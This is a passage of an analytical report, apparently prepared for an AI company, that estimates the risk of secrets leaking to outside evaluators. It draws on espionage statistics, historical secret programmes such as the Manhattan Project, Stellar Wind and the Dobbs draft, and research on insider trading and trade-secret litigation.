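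Public leakers may have other motives. Shamai Leibowitz, a contract linguist at the FBI, gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts of wiretapped conversations at the Israeli embassy because he was uneasy about Israeli lobbying in Washington and feared an attack on Iran. Seven convicted leakers are too few to give meaningful percentages for each motive.

Herbig does not report how long offenders had access before their first offence, so age is the nearest substitute. Half of the 1990–2015 group were 40 or older when they began, and none was under 20. In the 1980s group, 56% were under 30. Many of the recent offenders were therefore well into their working lives, which suggests that not everyone who leaks does so soon after gaining access.

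The share of spies who were contractors rose from 11% in the 1980s to 21% after 1990. But contractors had also become a large part of the cleared workforce. In 2012 they held about 34% of Top Secret clearances, according to ODNI figures reproduced by the campaign group Judicial Watch. Of the 45 recent offenders who were civil servants, soldiers or contractors, 14 (31%) were contractors. This comparison is rough because some of the offenders began offending long before 2012, but it gives no sign that contractors spy more often than employees.

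Long spying careers seem to have become rarer. Of the spies who began between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990. Some of this decline, which Herbig calls heartening, may not be real, because long careers that began recently are the most likely to remain undiscovered. Discovery can also come long after the spying ends. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, passed documents to Israel from 1979 to 1985, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2008.

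### What vetting can and cannot screen out

Vetting is best at finding facts that already exist when someone applies. Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers who wanted him to get a government job with access to secrets. He applied to the CIA and lied about his foreign contacts, and the authorities arrested him in 2010 before he saw a classified document.

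A determined applicant can still pass security vetting. Cuba recruited Ana Montes in the mid-1980s and gave her practice polygraph tests. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and passed on secrets for 17 years.

A check at hiring also can't detect a motive that develops later. Harold Nicholson had been a CIA officer since the 1980s when he began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, and he blamed a costly divorce. A routine polygraph in October 1995 raised suspicions, and he was arrested a year later. Repeated checks can catch such people, but often only after they have done harm. These checks also depend partly on honest answers. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command, had to report his foreign contacts, so he disguised his Chinese girlfriend on the forms by giving her a man's name.

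Leakers are even harder to predict because they are so rare. At the low leak rate, about 2 people in 10,000 would leak during a 20-year career. Suppose a test flagged 90% of future leakers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag about two future leakers and 100 honest people, and the agency could not tell them apart.

Vetting also covers only the people who go through it. Of the 186 offenders who passed or tried to pass defence secrets to foreign governments, 20 used an accomplice's access and 10 used clearances they no longer held. Randy Jeffries had no clearance, but he worked as a messenger for a firm that transcribed secret congressional testimony, and in 1985 he took home pages he was supposed to destroy. The firm had lied to government inspectors about its security.

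### Is the rate steady enough to multiply by *N*?

Multiplying a leak rate by the number of recipients assumes that the rate stays about the same, and the clearance data only loosely support that assumption. The yearly number of known cleared spies more than tripled in the 1980s and then fell back. Reported leaks rose from about 4 per million clearance holders in 2015 to about 30 per million in 2017, while the number of holders changed little. Part of that increase may reflect the government becoming more eager to report leaks. The Justice Department had 27 leak investigations open in 2017, compared with nine opened in the previous three years, according to The Intercept (2021).

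The rate may also depend on *N*. A former senior FBI official told The Intercept that leak investigations often fail because too many people had access to the information. Each member of a large group therefore runs less risk of getting caught. If fear of getting caught deters people, *p* will be higher in larger groups.

A few people, such as Montes, Snowden and the Navy radioman John Walker, probably account for most of the damage, though nobody has measured the damage from each case. Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 54 were stopped before they passed anything on, and 56 spied for five years or more. Walker, who had access to codes, spied for 20 years and was one of only four who earned $1 million or more. The product *pN* can estimate how many leaks to expect, but the harm depends mainly on how much information the worst recipient can access and how long they go unnoticed.

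Six people would have between a 0.005% and a 0.3% chance of at least one leak in a year, which is low even at the high estimate. For 1,000 people, the range is 0.8% to 38%, which is too wide to guide a decision. Clearance holders face prison if they leak, so evaluators bound only by a contract may leak at a higher rate.

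## What happened in secret programs as the circle of people widened?

Historians and investigators have counted the people involved in some individual secret programmes and know how long each secret lasted, which provides a different kind of evidence from clearance statistics. Four such programmes ranged in size from under a hundred people to more than a hundred thousand.

| Secret | People involved | Organisations | Time before it became public | Known covert leaks |
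|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (the American atomic bomb) | About 125,000 at its 1944 peak | US Army, universities, industrial firms, British and Canadian partners | About 3 years, until the US announced the bomb in August 1945 | At least five Soviet sources |
| Bletchley Park (British codebreaking) | About 9,000 at its peak in January 1945 | Codebreaking service, armed forces, American liaison staff | About 35 years, until 1974 | At least one Soviet source |
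| Stellar Wind (NSA surveillance) | 3,033 by January 2007 | Nine government bodies and several telecommunications companies | 4 years and 2 months | None known |
| Draft opinion in *Dobbs* | 91 | US Supreme Court | 81 days | None known |

In this table, the smallest circle leaked to the press fastest, and the two largest had no serious press leaks. This doesn't show that larger circles are safer, because the table covers only four famous cases, and the two largest were wartime projects whose staff mostly supported the purpose and mostly did not know what they were part of. Both wartime secrets also reached Moscow while the public knew nothing about them.

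### The atomic bomb

Roughly half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, because turnover was high. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required, and thousands of people at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated machines without knowing what the machines produced. In August 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand more had known that it involved atoms. Even if that guess was several times too low, only a small fraction of the workers could have revealed the bomb.

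Careless leaks were common. Army investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, and about 100 of suspected espionage. Little of this reached the newspapers, partly because government censors had asked editors to print nothing about atomic research. One exception came in March 1944, when a columnist for the *Cleveland Press* returned from a holiday in New Mexico and described a closed town run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, though the columnist could only guess at its purpose.

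Soviet intelligence had at least four sources at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. A fifth, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. American security caught none of them during the war, and by 1960 the public knew about only two of the five. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and the FBI arrested Greenglass that year, but the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s, Koval until 2007 or Seborer until 2019.

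The Fuchs case shows what can happen when the owner of a secret relies on another organisation's vetting. Fuchs was a German refugee and a communist who had begun passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941. He came to the United States in late 1943 with a mission of British scientists, about two dozen of whom eventually worked at Los Alamos. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had investigated them. Britain's security service had cleared Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist. One spy in such a small group is too little evidence to estimate a leak rate, but the Americans had taken on a risk they could not measure. An AI company is in a similar position if it lets an evaluator choose and vet its own staff.

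Having several sources also made each one more useful. Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information, but Hall and Fuchs separately described the design of the plutonium bomb, so the officials could compare the two accounts. A second covert leak to the same rival can therefore do harm even when it contains little new information.

### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park was the centre of Britain's effort to read German and other enemy messages. Many of its staff were young women who operated machines or kept card indexes, and most knew little about the work in the next building. They had promised secrecy, and for decades many did not tell even their spouses. The British public learned about the work in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped organise the distribution of the decoded messages, published *The Ultra Secret*.

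John Cairncross was already a Soviet agent when he joined Bletchley Park in 1942. He worked there as a translator for about a year and smuggled decoded German messages to his Soviet contact, including material on the German air force before the battle of Kursk in 1943. British investigators linked him to Soviet intelligence in 1951, after they found his notes in the flat of another spy, Guy Burgess. He admitted spying in 1964, and journalists exposed him in 1979.

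Bletchley Park kept its work secret from the press but not from Moscow, which was reading some of its output three decades before the British public knew about the codebreaking. People often cite Bletchley as proof that thousands of people can keep a secret, but it is good evidence only that they can keep one from the press, at least when they believe in the work and fear prosecution.

### How the Stellar Wind list grew

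Stellar Wind is the best case for studying growth, because the government recorded how many people it cleared and when. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain calls, emails and communications records inside the United States without the court orders that the law normally required. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency cleared about 90 of its own employees within a week. The list of cleared people grew to more than 190 after 30 days, more than 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007.

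The last figure counts everyone ever cleared, so fewer people had access at any one time. Security staff reviewed the list every quarter, and employees who moved to a new post lost their access unless they could justify it again. But the total covers only government bodies, so it leaves out cleared employees at the three companies that supplied the NSA with the contents of calls and emails.

Of the 3,033 people, 1,936 were at the NSA, 467 at the FBI and 460 at the CIA. Another 64 were at the Justice Department, 60 in Congress and 14 at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps in intelligence cases. The remaining 32 worked at the White House, the ODNI and elsewhere in the Defense Department. Justice, Congress and the court, the bodies best placed to judge whether the programme was legal, accounted for 138 people, or about 4.5%. Before the press revealed the programme,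 only two judges and one clerk at the court knew about it.

General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, let the programme manager approve operational staff at the three agencies, but he needed White House permission to clear members of Congress, judges, lawyers for the companies and the NSA's own inspector general. This was an odd place to be strict if the aim was to limit headcount. Between June 2002 and January 2007 the list of cleared people grew by about 46 a month, so doubling the number from Justice, Congress and the court would have added as many people as three months of ordinary growth. The stricter rule would make sense if such people leaked far more often than NSA analysts, but nobody has shown that they did.

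The NSA sometimes weighed the risk of adding one more party. In April 2003 its officials met executives of an unnamed company whose help they wanted. When the company's general counsel asked to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA stopped seeking the company's help because it judged that the risk of further disclosure outweighed what the company could offer.

### The cost of keeping people off the list

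The inspector general did not learn about Stellar Wind until August 2002, ten months after it began. His office could not establish exactly why. The NSA's general counsel said the president would not allow the inspector general to be told sooner, while Hayden thought telling him would not have been appropriate before operations settled down. The inspector general had started the job only that April.

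By then, some NSA staff had broken the terms of the president's order without knowing it. The official who approved targets for wiretapping was not allowed to read the order, and David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, refused to let operational staff see its terms. The inspector general found that this restriction was a primary cause of two early violations. In February 2003, the inspector general's office also learned of violations that the NSA had not reported to its overseers, because none of them was cleared to read the report. The following month, Hayden began sending key managers a written explanation of the order.

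Limits on clearances kept the Justice Department from adequately reviewing the legality of the President's Surveillance Program at the start, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel advising on the programme. His replacement, Patrick Philbin, found that Yoo's memoranda had left out a section of the surveillance law that dealt with wartime. Philbin and other newly cleared lawyers concluded that part of the programme lacked legal support, and the resulting dispute with the White House nearly led several senior officials to resign in March 2004.

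The harm from these restrictions was limited. The NSA's inspector general and lawyers said they could do their work without reading Yoo's opinion, and the inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. The restrictions may also have delayed a leak, though this can't be checked.

### Who told the *New York Times*

The *New York Times* revealed part of the programme on 16 December 2005. Its reporters relied on nearly a dozen sources, according to Ridenhour Prizes' *Truth-Telling Prize Recipient, 2009*, a whistleblower award's page. Two of the sources are publicly known. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, held a high-level clearance, according to Infowarrior's *NSA Wiretapping*, a repost of a 2008 *Newsweek* article, but he was not on the Stellar Wind list. Russell Tice had worked at the NSA, which revoked his clearance in May 2005, according to *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND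 report* (2020), on the intelligence blog Electrospaces. It is not established whether Tice was ever on the list.

Tamm worked out that Stellar Wind existed from the steps his office took to hide it. He prepared applications to the surveillance court, some of which used information from the programme. James Baker, who ran the office, had also discovered the programme, after some sleuthing over "strange, unattributed" language, according to TheBlaze's *Classified Report Reveals How a Government Lawyer Discovered a Secret NSA Surveillance* (2015).

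Once cleared, Baker was one of only three people in the Justice Department who knew about Stellar Wind in January 2002, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009). To keep the court properly informed, he asked his staff to send information from every terrorism application to the NSA, but he could not tell them why. NSA staff wrote "yes" or "no" beside each item, and a "yes" sent the application to the one judge who was cleared. Baker's lawyers began to ask questions about the procedure.

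In FRONTLINE's interview *Thomas Tamm*, Tamm described how a secret program looked from inside. Everyone called it "the program", and it affected perhaps 5% to 10% of cases. Only the attorney general could sign those applications, because his deputy was not cleared, so staff sometimes had to fly across the country for a signature. A supervisor told Tamm that she assumed the program was illegal and did not want to ask. Baker offered to sign any application that made a lawyer uncomfortable. Later, a senior colleague mentioned that the attorney general might be indicted.

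Tamm then asked a Senate staff member whether Congress knew. He said he would have dropped the matter if it did. Hayden had briefed the leaders of both intelligence committees as early as October 2001, but when Tamm met the staff member again months later, she told him she could not say whether Congress knew. He called the newspaper from a pay phone in 2004. This is Tamm's own account, which he gave years later and had reason to tell in his favor, though the inspector general's findings support the parts about the office.

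Tamm told Democracy Now!'s *DOJ Drops Probe of Whistleblower Who Exposed Bush-Era Domestic Spying, Thomas Tamm* that his conclusion had been "kind of an educated guess". He said the reporters already had sources at the NSA and the CIA. Those sources remain unnamed, and some may well have been among the 3,033 people on the list. If the list grew steadily between the recorded dates, its members had accumulated about 5,000 person-years by December 2005. The leak rates drawn from clearance records would put the chance of at least one leak between about 4% and about 90%, so the outcome is consistent with almost any estimate.

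Tamm still fits the simple formula poorly, because he leaked a secret that nobody had given him. Keeping his office off the list lowered *N* but left a group of puzzled lawyers who could see that something was wrong. Official channels could be closed to people in this position. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention*, the NSA told Tice that the congressional intelligence committees were not cleared to hear a complaint he wanted to make, though his complaint may have concerned another programme.

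Investigators probably traced Tamm through an email he had sent the Senate staff member from his government account. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation in 2011. His only formal penalty was a public censure from a Washington court, which treated his wish to see the law obeyed as a mitigating factor, according to ABA Journal's *Former Justice Department lawyer is censured for telling journalist about wiretap program*.

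### Snowden and Teixeira

The figures for Stellar Wind became public in 2013, when Snowden leaked files that included the inspector general's draft report, which counted everyone cleared for the program. His access came from his work on the NSA's computer systems, not from being on the list of people cleared.

Snowden had searched for the classified findings in 2009, while working in Japan, without finding them. He later said he came across the draft in Hawaii in 2012 while searching a lower-security system for documents that should not have been there, though his memoir suggests an earlier date. The journalist Barton Gellman traced the copy to a senior official who had visited Hawaii. When the official logged in there, the system copied his personal files to a local store that Snowden could open. The quarterly reviews of the Stellar Wind list could not have prevented this because they covered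 people, not copies of files.

Jack Teixeira had similar access. He was a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit, and he held a Top Secret clearance for that work. From 2022 he shared classified material, including assessments of the war in Ukraine, with a Discord chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

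In September 2022, Teixeira's superiors noticed him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop. They recorded further concerns that October and the following January. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of them had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials, who could have ended the leaks months earlier. Teixeira's account let him read what was on the network, although his job of keeping it running did not require him to.

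On a shared network, *N* has to include anyone whose account can open a backup or a temporary file. An administrator who leaks can expose hundreds of programmes, while a compartment member may expose one.

### The *Dobbs* draft

Very few people had access to the Supreme Court's draft opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case that ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. They were the nine justices and 82 employees. Justice Samuel Alito circulated the draft inside the court on 10 February 2022, and *Politico* published it on 2 May.

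Investigators led by the court's marshal, Gail Curley, interviewed 97 employees and examined computers, printers and phone records. All the employees denied giving the draft to *Politico*, but some admitted telling their spouses about it or about the justices' votes. Curley also spoke to the justices but did not ask them to sign the sworn statements she required of employees. In January 2023 she reported that she could not identify the leaker.

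One leak in 81 days from 91 people greatly overstates the usual leak rate, because the court decides about 60 argued cases a year and similar groups had handled drafts for decades without a full one reaching the press before the decision. The *Dobbs* draft was also far more valuable to a leaker than most, since it would affect millions of people and was not yet final. A rate based on ordinary drafts would therefore have greatly underestimated its risk of leaking.

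A small list should at least make a leaker easier to find if there are records of who handled the secret. Curley found that the court could not reliably track who had printed or moved its documents, and that working from home during the pandemic had made it easier to take them out of the building.

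## Do business deals leak more when more parties know about them?

The *Dobbs* investigators had a complete list of recipients but only one leak to study. Company takeovers allow a better test because there are hundreds of them, the number of parties varies, and a leak can show up on the stock market before the announcement. A buyer normally offers shareholders more than the current price, so anyone who hears of a bid early can buy shares and sell them at a profit after the announcement. Trading on such a tip is usually illegal, but it is common enough to be detectable in market data.

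Acharya and Johnson (2010), in *More insiders, more insider trading*, used those traces to study whether bids with more participants leak more. Wall Street already believed that they do. The paper quotes a remark in a 1981 paper on mergers that "every time you let in another person, the chance of a leak increases geometrically". The simple formula for leaks predicts slower growth, with the risk rising roughly in proportion to the number of recipients and then flattening.

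### Reading a leak from trading records

The two economists studied 178 bids, each worth more than $100 million, for listed American companies between 2000 and 2006. The bidders were mainly private-equity firms, which pool investors' money to buy whole companies. Everyone involved in such a bid knows the same valuable fact, and its secrecy ends on a known date.

Acharya and Johnson estimated normal trading for each target company from three months of daily data, once with a plain average and once adjusting for the day of the week, recent trading and movements in the whole market. They then measured how far each of the last five trading days before the bid rose above normal, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the figure usually varies from day to day). One score took the most abnormal day, which would catch a burst of buying. Another added up the excess on every above-normal day,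 which would catch an insider who bought a little at a time. They applied both scores and both versions of normal to the share price and to the number of shares traded, which gave eight measures of suspicious trading per bid.

The scores seem to respond to the bids. Nine companies had a day just before the announcement when the share price rose more than five standard deviations above normal, but only one had such a day in a five-day window three months earlier.

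To count the parties, they used a commercial database that lists the firms putting up equity, or ownership money, for each bid. Seventy-nine bids had one equity partner, 64 had two and 35 had three or more. They also counted lead banks, which organise a large loan and share it out among other lenders. One count covered the lead banks on all of the target's current loans and had a median of five. A narrower count covered only the lead banks on loans made after the bid, which probably financed the buyout.

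### What the 178 bids showed

The table shows the change in the suspicion score associated with each additional party, after adjusting for the target's size. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of 2 or more is unlikely to arise by chance.

| Market | Bids | Parties counted | Change in score per added party | Tests with a t-statistic of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
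| Shares | 178 | Equity partners | 0.28 to 0.44 | 7 of 8 |
| Shares | 178 | All the target's lead banks | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0 of 8 |
| Share options | 83 | Equity partners | 0.33 to 0.64 | 3 of 8 |
| Credit default swaps | 22 | All the target's lead banks | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0 of 4 |
| Credit default swaps | 22 | Lead banks financing the buyout | 0.47 to 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Bonds | 34 | All the target's lead banks | 0.07 to 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
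| Bonds | 34 | Lead banks financing the buyout | 0.11 to 0.29 | 3 of 4 |

Bids with more equity partners had more suspicious share trading on all eight measures, and the weakest result had a t-statistic of 1.96. On the most abnormal day, each extra partner was associated with a price rise about 0.3 standard deviations further above normal. The eight results come from the same bids, and the two ways of scoring give very similar answers, so they don't count as eight separate confirmations.

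The result for shares changed little when Acharya and Johnson added the bid premium, the share's volatility and other controls. It also changed little when they controlled for the year, so the growth of both buyout groups and merger speculation over the period does not explain it. When they replaced the five-day window with a ten-day one ending two days before the bid, the link with the most abnormal day's volume held, but the link with the sum of above-normal volume disappeared.

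The results for credit default swaps look stronger, but they come from only 22 bids, nearly all from 2006. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company fails to repay its debts. Buyouts usually add new debt to the target, which makes default more likely and the contract more valuable, so a lender who knows about a bid early has a reason to buy one. The link with the number of financing banks stayed strong when the economists added further controls, but that meant fitting ten explanatory variables to 22 bids, too many for a reliable estimate.

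### Each group seems to trade in its own market

The number of equity partners, but not the number of banks, predicted unusual trading in shares and, less firmly, in options. Only the number of banks predicted unusual trading in credit default swaps. This suggests that each group, or the people it talks to, trades in the markets where it already does business. A bank's trading desk can buy a credit default swap quickly, while private-equity partners may discuss a target with analysts who follow its shares.

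Prices in the different markets influence one another, so insider trading in one could move prices in another. Acharya and Johnson checked for this by repeating the tests without the targets that also had one of the other markets. The equity-partner effect on shares remained when they excluded companies with credit default swaps, but it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded companies with traded options, which left 97 bids. This was partly because the sample was smaller, but much of the insider trading may also have taken place in options, with share prices only following.

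The number of banks predicted suspicious trading in credit default swaps only when Acharya and Johnson counted just the banks financing the buyout. Bankers told them that a bidder typically approaches a few lenders in confidence, and these become the lead banks. Other lenders join after the announcement. A count of every lead bank with a relationship to the target may therefore include many that knew nothing, which would explain why it failed to predict trading in credit default swaps. In bonds, this broader count did go with suspicious trading, at least on the score that added up all the abnormal days. Acharya and Johnson took this as a sign that news of a bid leaks from the financing banks to the target's other lenders, or to lenders who might join later.

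The number of relationship banks also matters when they all hold the same secret. Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, studied ordinary lending to American companies between 2001 and 2004, where borrowers routinely give their banks confidential forecasts and plans. They treated the share price as a record of public news and looked for cases in which the price of a company's credit default swap moved first and the share price followed. This happened only with bad news and only for companies that later got into trouble, which is when banks had the most to gain from buying protection. The effect grew with the number of banks that had a lending relationship with the company. They found no sign that this trading made the markets less liquid or distorted prices, so a leak can harm the owner of a secret without visibly harming the market.

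### Why more insiders need not mean more trading

Economic theory does not guarantee that more insiders will lead to more insider trading. If several people know the same fact and compete to profit from it, they can push the price to its new level almost at once. In the standard models, two competing insiders are enough to do this, and increasing the number to twenty adds very little.

Enforcement can also cancel the effect. If regulators always investigated when trading before a bid passed a known limit, and always caught the guilty, ten insiders would have to stay under the same limit as one, and would buy the same total amount as one insider alone.

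Acharya and Johnson built this idea into a model in which regulators have a limited budget and can't tell an insider's order from an ordinary one. They investigate when total buying exceeds a ceiling V, which may depend on the number of insiders, N. An insider who buys x shares at price a, before a bid at price H, expects to gain

(H − a) · x · F − P · (1 − F)

Here F is the chance that total buying stays under the ceiling, and P is a fixed penalty paid on top of giving back the profit. Each purchase lowers F for everybody, but each insider considers only their own expected loss. Larger groups therefore trade more aggressively at any given ceiling.

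Under the model's assumptions, the best policy is to set the ceiling so low for large groups that nobody in them trades, even if that means tolerating some trading by a lone insider. This works because insiders must split the profit the ceiling allows, while each faces the full penalty. In an invented example, the ceiling allows $1 million in profit and each insider expects a $200,000 penalty. One person would trade, but ten people would make only $100,000 each and would do better to obey the law.

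If regulators had followed this policy, suspicious trading should not have risen with the number of equity partners. It did rise, so Acharya and Johnson suspect that enforcement had not adapted to larger buyout groups. They infer this from their model and knew of no direct evidence that regulators had become less successful. They accept that insiders with limited money or a dislike of risk may compete less fiercely than the theory assumes, in which case each additional insider would increase trading. Larger groups might also trade more openly, which would make their trading easier to detect even if they did nothing more that was illegal. The data on the bids can't distinguish between these explanations.

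Enforcement can lag for practical reasons. *More Insiders, More Insider Trading* (Acharya and Johnson, 2008) points out that regulators who spot unusual trading must still find out who was behind it and whether it was legal, which is hard in privately negotiated contracts such as credit default swaps. Insiders who know the limit can also stay just below it, so the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2020), argued for deliberately vague rules.

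The theory matters for AI companies because it treats *p*, the leak rate, as something the owner of the secret can influence. If checks became stricter as the list of recipients grew, the extra risk from a longer list could be small. However, regulators can watch a public trading record, and a company whose training method has reached a rival has no similar record to watch.

### What the count and the scores miss

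Acharya and Johnson counted organisations rather than people, so one bid with three equity partners might involve thirty people and another three hundred. Their count leaves out lawyers, accountants, the target's own managers, and rival bidders who looked at the company and withdrew. The 2007 bid for the Texas energy company TXU involved seven investment banks and twelve law firms. The estimates therefore show the direction of the effect but do not give a value for *p* or for *r*, the rate for an organisation that holds a copy.

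Larger deals have more participants, and they also attract more attention. The median market value of the target was $351 million in bids with one equity partner and $1.1 billion in bids with three or more. The economists adjusted for size in every test, but size is also a rough guide to the number of insiders they could not count. Adjusting for it may therefore remove part of the effect they were looking for, while adjusting imperfectly may leave some of the effect of the extra attention in the result. Random mistakes in the counts are less worrying because they would usually hide a link instead of creating one.

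Suspicious trading is an imperfect sign of a leak. A bidder may legally buy some of the target's shares before making an offer, and speculators sometimes guess correctly from public information. Insiders who trade for themselves without telling anyone have misused the secret but not leaked it, in the sense used here. Some leaks also leave no trace in the trading of the target's shares, because the person who receives the tip buys shares in a similar company instead or doesn't trade at all.

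Most illegal trading may also be too small to notice. *Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) covers the insider trading cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013. In the median case, the illegal trades came to 0.63% of the company's normal daily trading. Share prices rose by an extra 0.2 percentage points on days when insiders were active, whereas the median buyout target's price typically moved by about 2.7% in a day. Some statistics may detect illegal trading better. In a seminar abstract for *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern reported that two patterns in the flow of buy and sell orders reliably predicted illegal trades when the information was short-lived. The buyout scores used prices and volumes, so they probably caught mainly the larger leaks.

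### How tips travel

Ahern's cases show what happens after the first recipient talks. They involve 622 people, 1,139 tips and $928 million in illegal profits. Just over half of the events were mergers or similar deals. He sorted the people into 183 networks according to who had told whom.

| People in the network | Networks |
|---|---|
| 1 (traded or held the information, told nobody) | 59 |
| 2 | 60 |
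| 3 or 4 | 36 |
| 5 to 10 | 22 |
| More than 10 | 6 |

In 64 of the 183 networks (35%), the secret reached at least three people. One tip in 2007 began with a credit analyst at the bank UBS, who learned through his job that the software company Kronos would be sold. He told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin the same day. She told four people, and the news spread through friends of friends until at least ten people besides the analyst knew. The sale became public nine days after the first tip, by which time the group had made $2.9 million.

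People mostly told those they trusted. Of the 461 pairs in which one person tipped another, 23% were relatives, 35% were friends and 35% knew each other through business, with some overlap. In 21% of pairs the court papers mentioned no social tie, often because a firm had paid one person to advise the other. The two people in a pair lived a median of 26 miles apart. When a tip passed between a boss and a subordinate, the subordinate gave it 63% of the time, perhaps to win favour.

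Most of the first links in the chain were between friends or relatives, and the original source waited 12 days on average before telling anyone. By the fourth link, two-thirds of the links were between business contacts, and 92% of people passed on the tip the same day they got it. An owner therefore has some time to stop a leak at the start but almost none later.

Top executives were the original source of 34% of first-link tips, and outside advisers such as bankers, lawyers and accountants were the source of 26%. Twenty-four of the people in the cases were company directors. These percentages can't show whether executives leak more often than advisers, because nobody knows how many of each held secrets and kept them.

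Prosecuted cases are also a skewed sample. Regulators are more likely to notice large profits and large networks, so the figures probably exaggerate how far a typical tip spreads. But court papers omit people who heard a secret and did nothing with it. Ahern compared the people who received tips with a tipper's other relatives and associates, and found that wives and sisters were less likely than male friends to be among the recipients. Tippers may have told these women less often, or the women may just not have traded or been caught.

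### A rough comparison with cleared people

Finance researchers Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, whom Ahern cites, estimate that illegal trading comes before 25% of merger announcements. In Ahern's merger cases, an average of about 31 trading days passed between the original source learning the secret and the announcement. If 100 people knew of a typical deal for that long, a 25% chance of misuse implies a leak rate of roughly 2.3% per person per year. If 500 people knew, the rate would be about 0.5%. Both headcounts are guesses.

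Even the lower figure is about ten times the high estimate for people with security clearances, which was 480 in a million. Part of the gap exists because the 25% includes insiders who traded without telling anyone. The rest may reflect motive, since a merger tip makes money within weeks through an anonymous market, and the tipper doesn't need to find a foreign spy or a journalist.

Most of an AI company's secrets are harder to sell than news of a takeover. Unpublished test results are an exception if the company's shares are traded, because a surprisingly good or bad score could move the price. If Anthropic were listed on a stock market, an evaluator with access to its unreleased scores would be in much the same position as a banker working on a takeover, so the leak rate for deals may be a better guide to that risk than the leak rate for classified work.

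## Do companies lose trade secrets through their own staff or through outside partners?

News of a takeover is valuable for a few weeks, but a manufacturing method or a customer list can stay valuable for years. When companies sue over the suspected theft of such secrets, they usually accuse a current or former employee. A large minority of cases involve outside firms that worked with the company, but the split depends heavily on which losses reach a court.

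### Whom companies sue

Almeling, Snyder and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts*, read 394 written decisions by US federal district courts, comprising a random sample from 1950 to 2007 and every decision from 2008 that fitted their definition. They sorted the alleged takers by their relationship to the secret's owner. Their "business partner" category includes suppliers, customers, licensees, joint ventures and future partners, so it would cover a firm that saw a secret while negotiating a deal.

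| Alleged taker | 1950–2007 (273 decisions) | 2008 (121 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former employee | 142 (52%) | 71 (59%) |
| Business partner | 109 (40%) | 37 (31%) |
| Unrelated third party | 8 (3%) | 10 (8%) |
| Other or unknown | 19 (7%) | 6 (5%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases involved both an employee and a business partner.

The same lawyers then studied state courts, coding 358 of 2,077 appellate decisions from 1995 to 2009, according to *New article on trade secret litigation in state courts released* (2011), a post on a trade-secrets law blog. The alleged taker was an employee in 78% of these cases and an employee or business partner in 93%, according to ipduck's *O'Melveny & Myers' Trade Secret Litigation Studies* (2011), so partners acting without an employee account for about 15%. Almeling and colleagues suggest that federal courts see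 more disputes between businesses because they hear cases between parties from different states and cases involving larger sums.

*The DTSA at One* (Levine and Seaman, 2018) examined court filings from the first year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 law that lets companies bring trade-secret claims in federal court. The typical case again involved a former employee who allegedly took secrets to a competitor. Companies filed more than 1,500 trade-secret suits in federal district courts in 2025, a record, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation* (2026).

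### Which losses never reach a judge

Almeling and colleagues caution that their figures describe judicial decisions, not thefts. Many thefts cause no dispute, many disputes never become lawsuits, and many lawsuits end without a written decision. Their coding also involved judgement. When two of them coded the same cases, their agreement averaged 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

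The federal study probably undercounts employees, because former employees often concede early and few such cases produce a written decision. IPWatchdog's *Reports Shows Significant Increase in Trade Secret Litigation Since Passage of DTSA* (2018) reports data from the legal analytics firm Lex Machina on 659 cases that ended in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its ruling. The company bringing the claim won 656 of them, and the defendant was very often a former employee.

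Partners are undercounted for different reasons. Almeling and colleagues left out suits that rested only on breach of a non-disclosure agreement, the natural claim against a firm that signed one. A company may also prefer to settle quietly with a supplier it still needs. Owners were also twice as likely to win an early court order against an employee as against a business partner, which gives them a reason to sue the employee.

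Lawsuits probably undercount strangers most of all. A company can't sue a thief it hasn't identified, and most American judgments can't be enforced against a hacker working for a foreign government. The small number of strangers in Almeling and colleagues' data therefore can't support their conclusion that fears of outside espionage "may be overblown". Levine and Seaman saw a similar pattern and instead doubted that the 2016 law was much use against foreign cyberespionage.

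The secrets in these cases also differ from AI secrets. Nearly a third of the federal decisions involved customer lists, and a departing salesperson is an obvious suspect in such a case.

### Suits between AI companies

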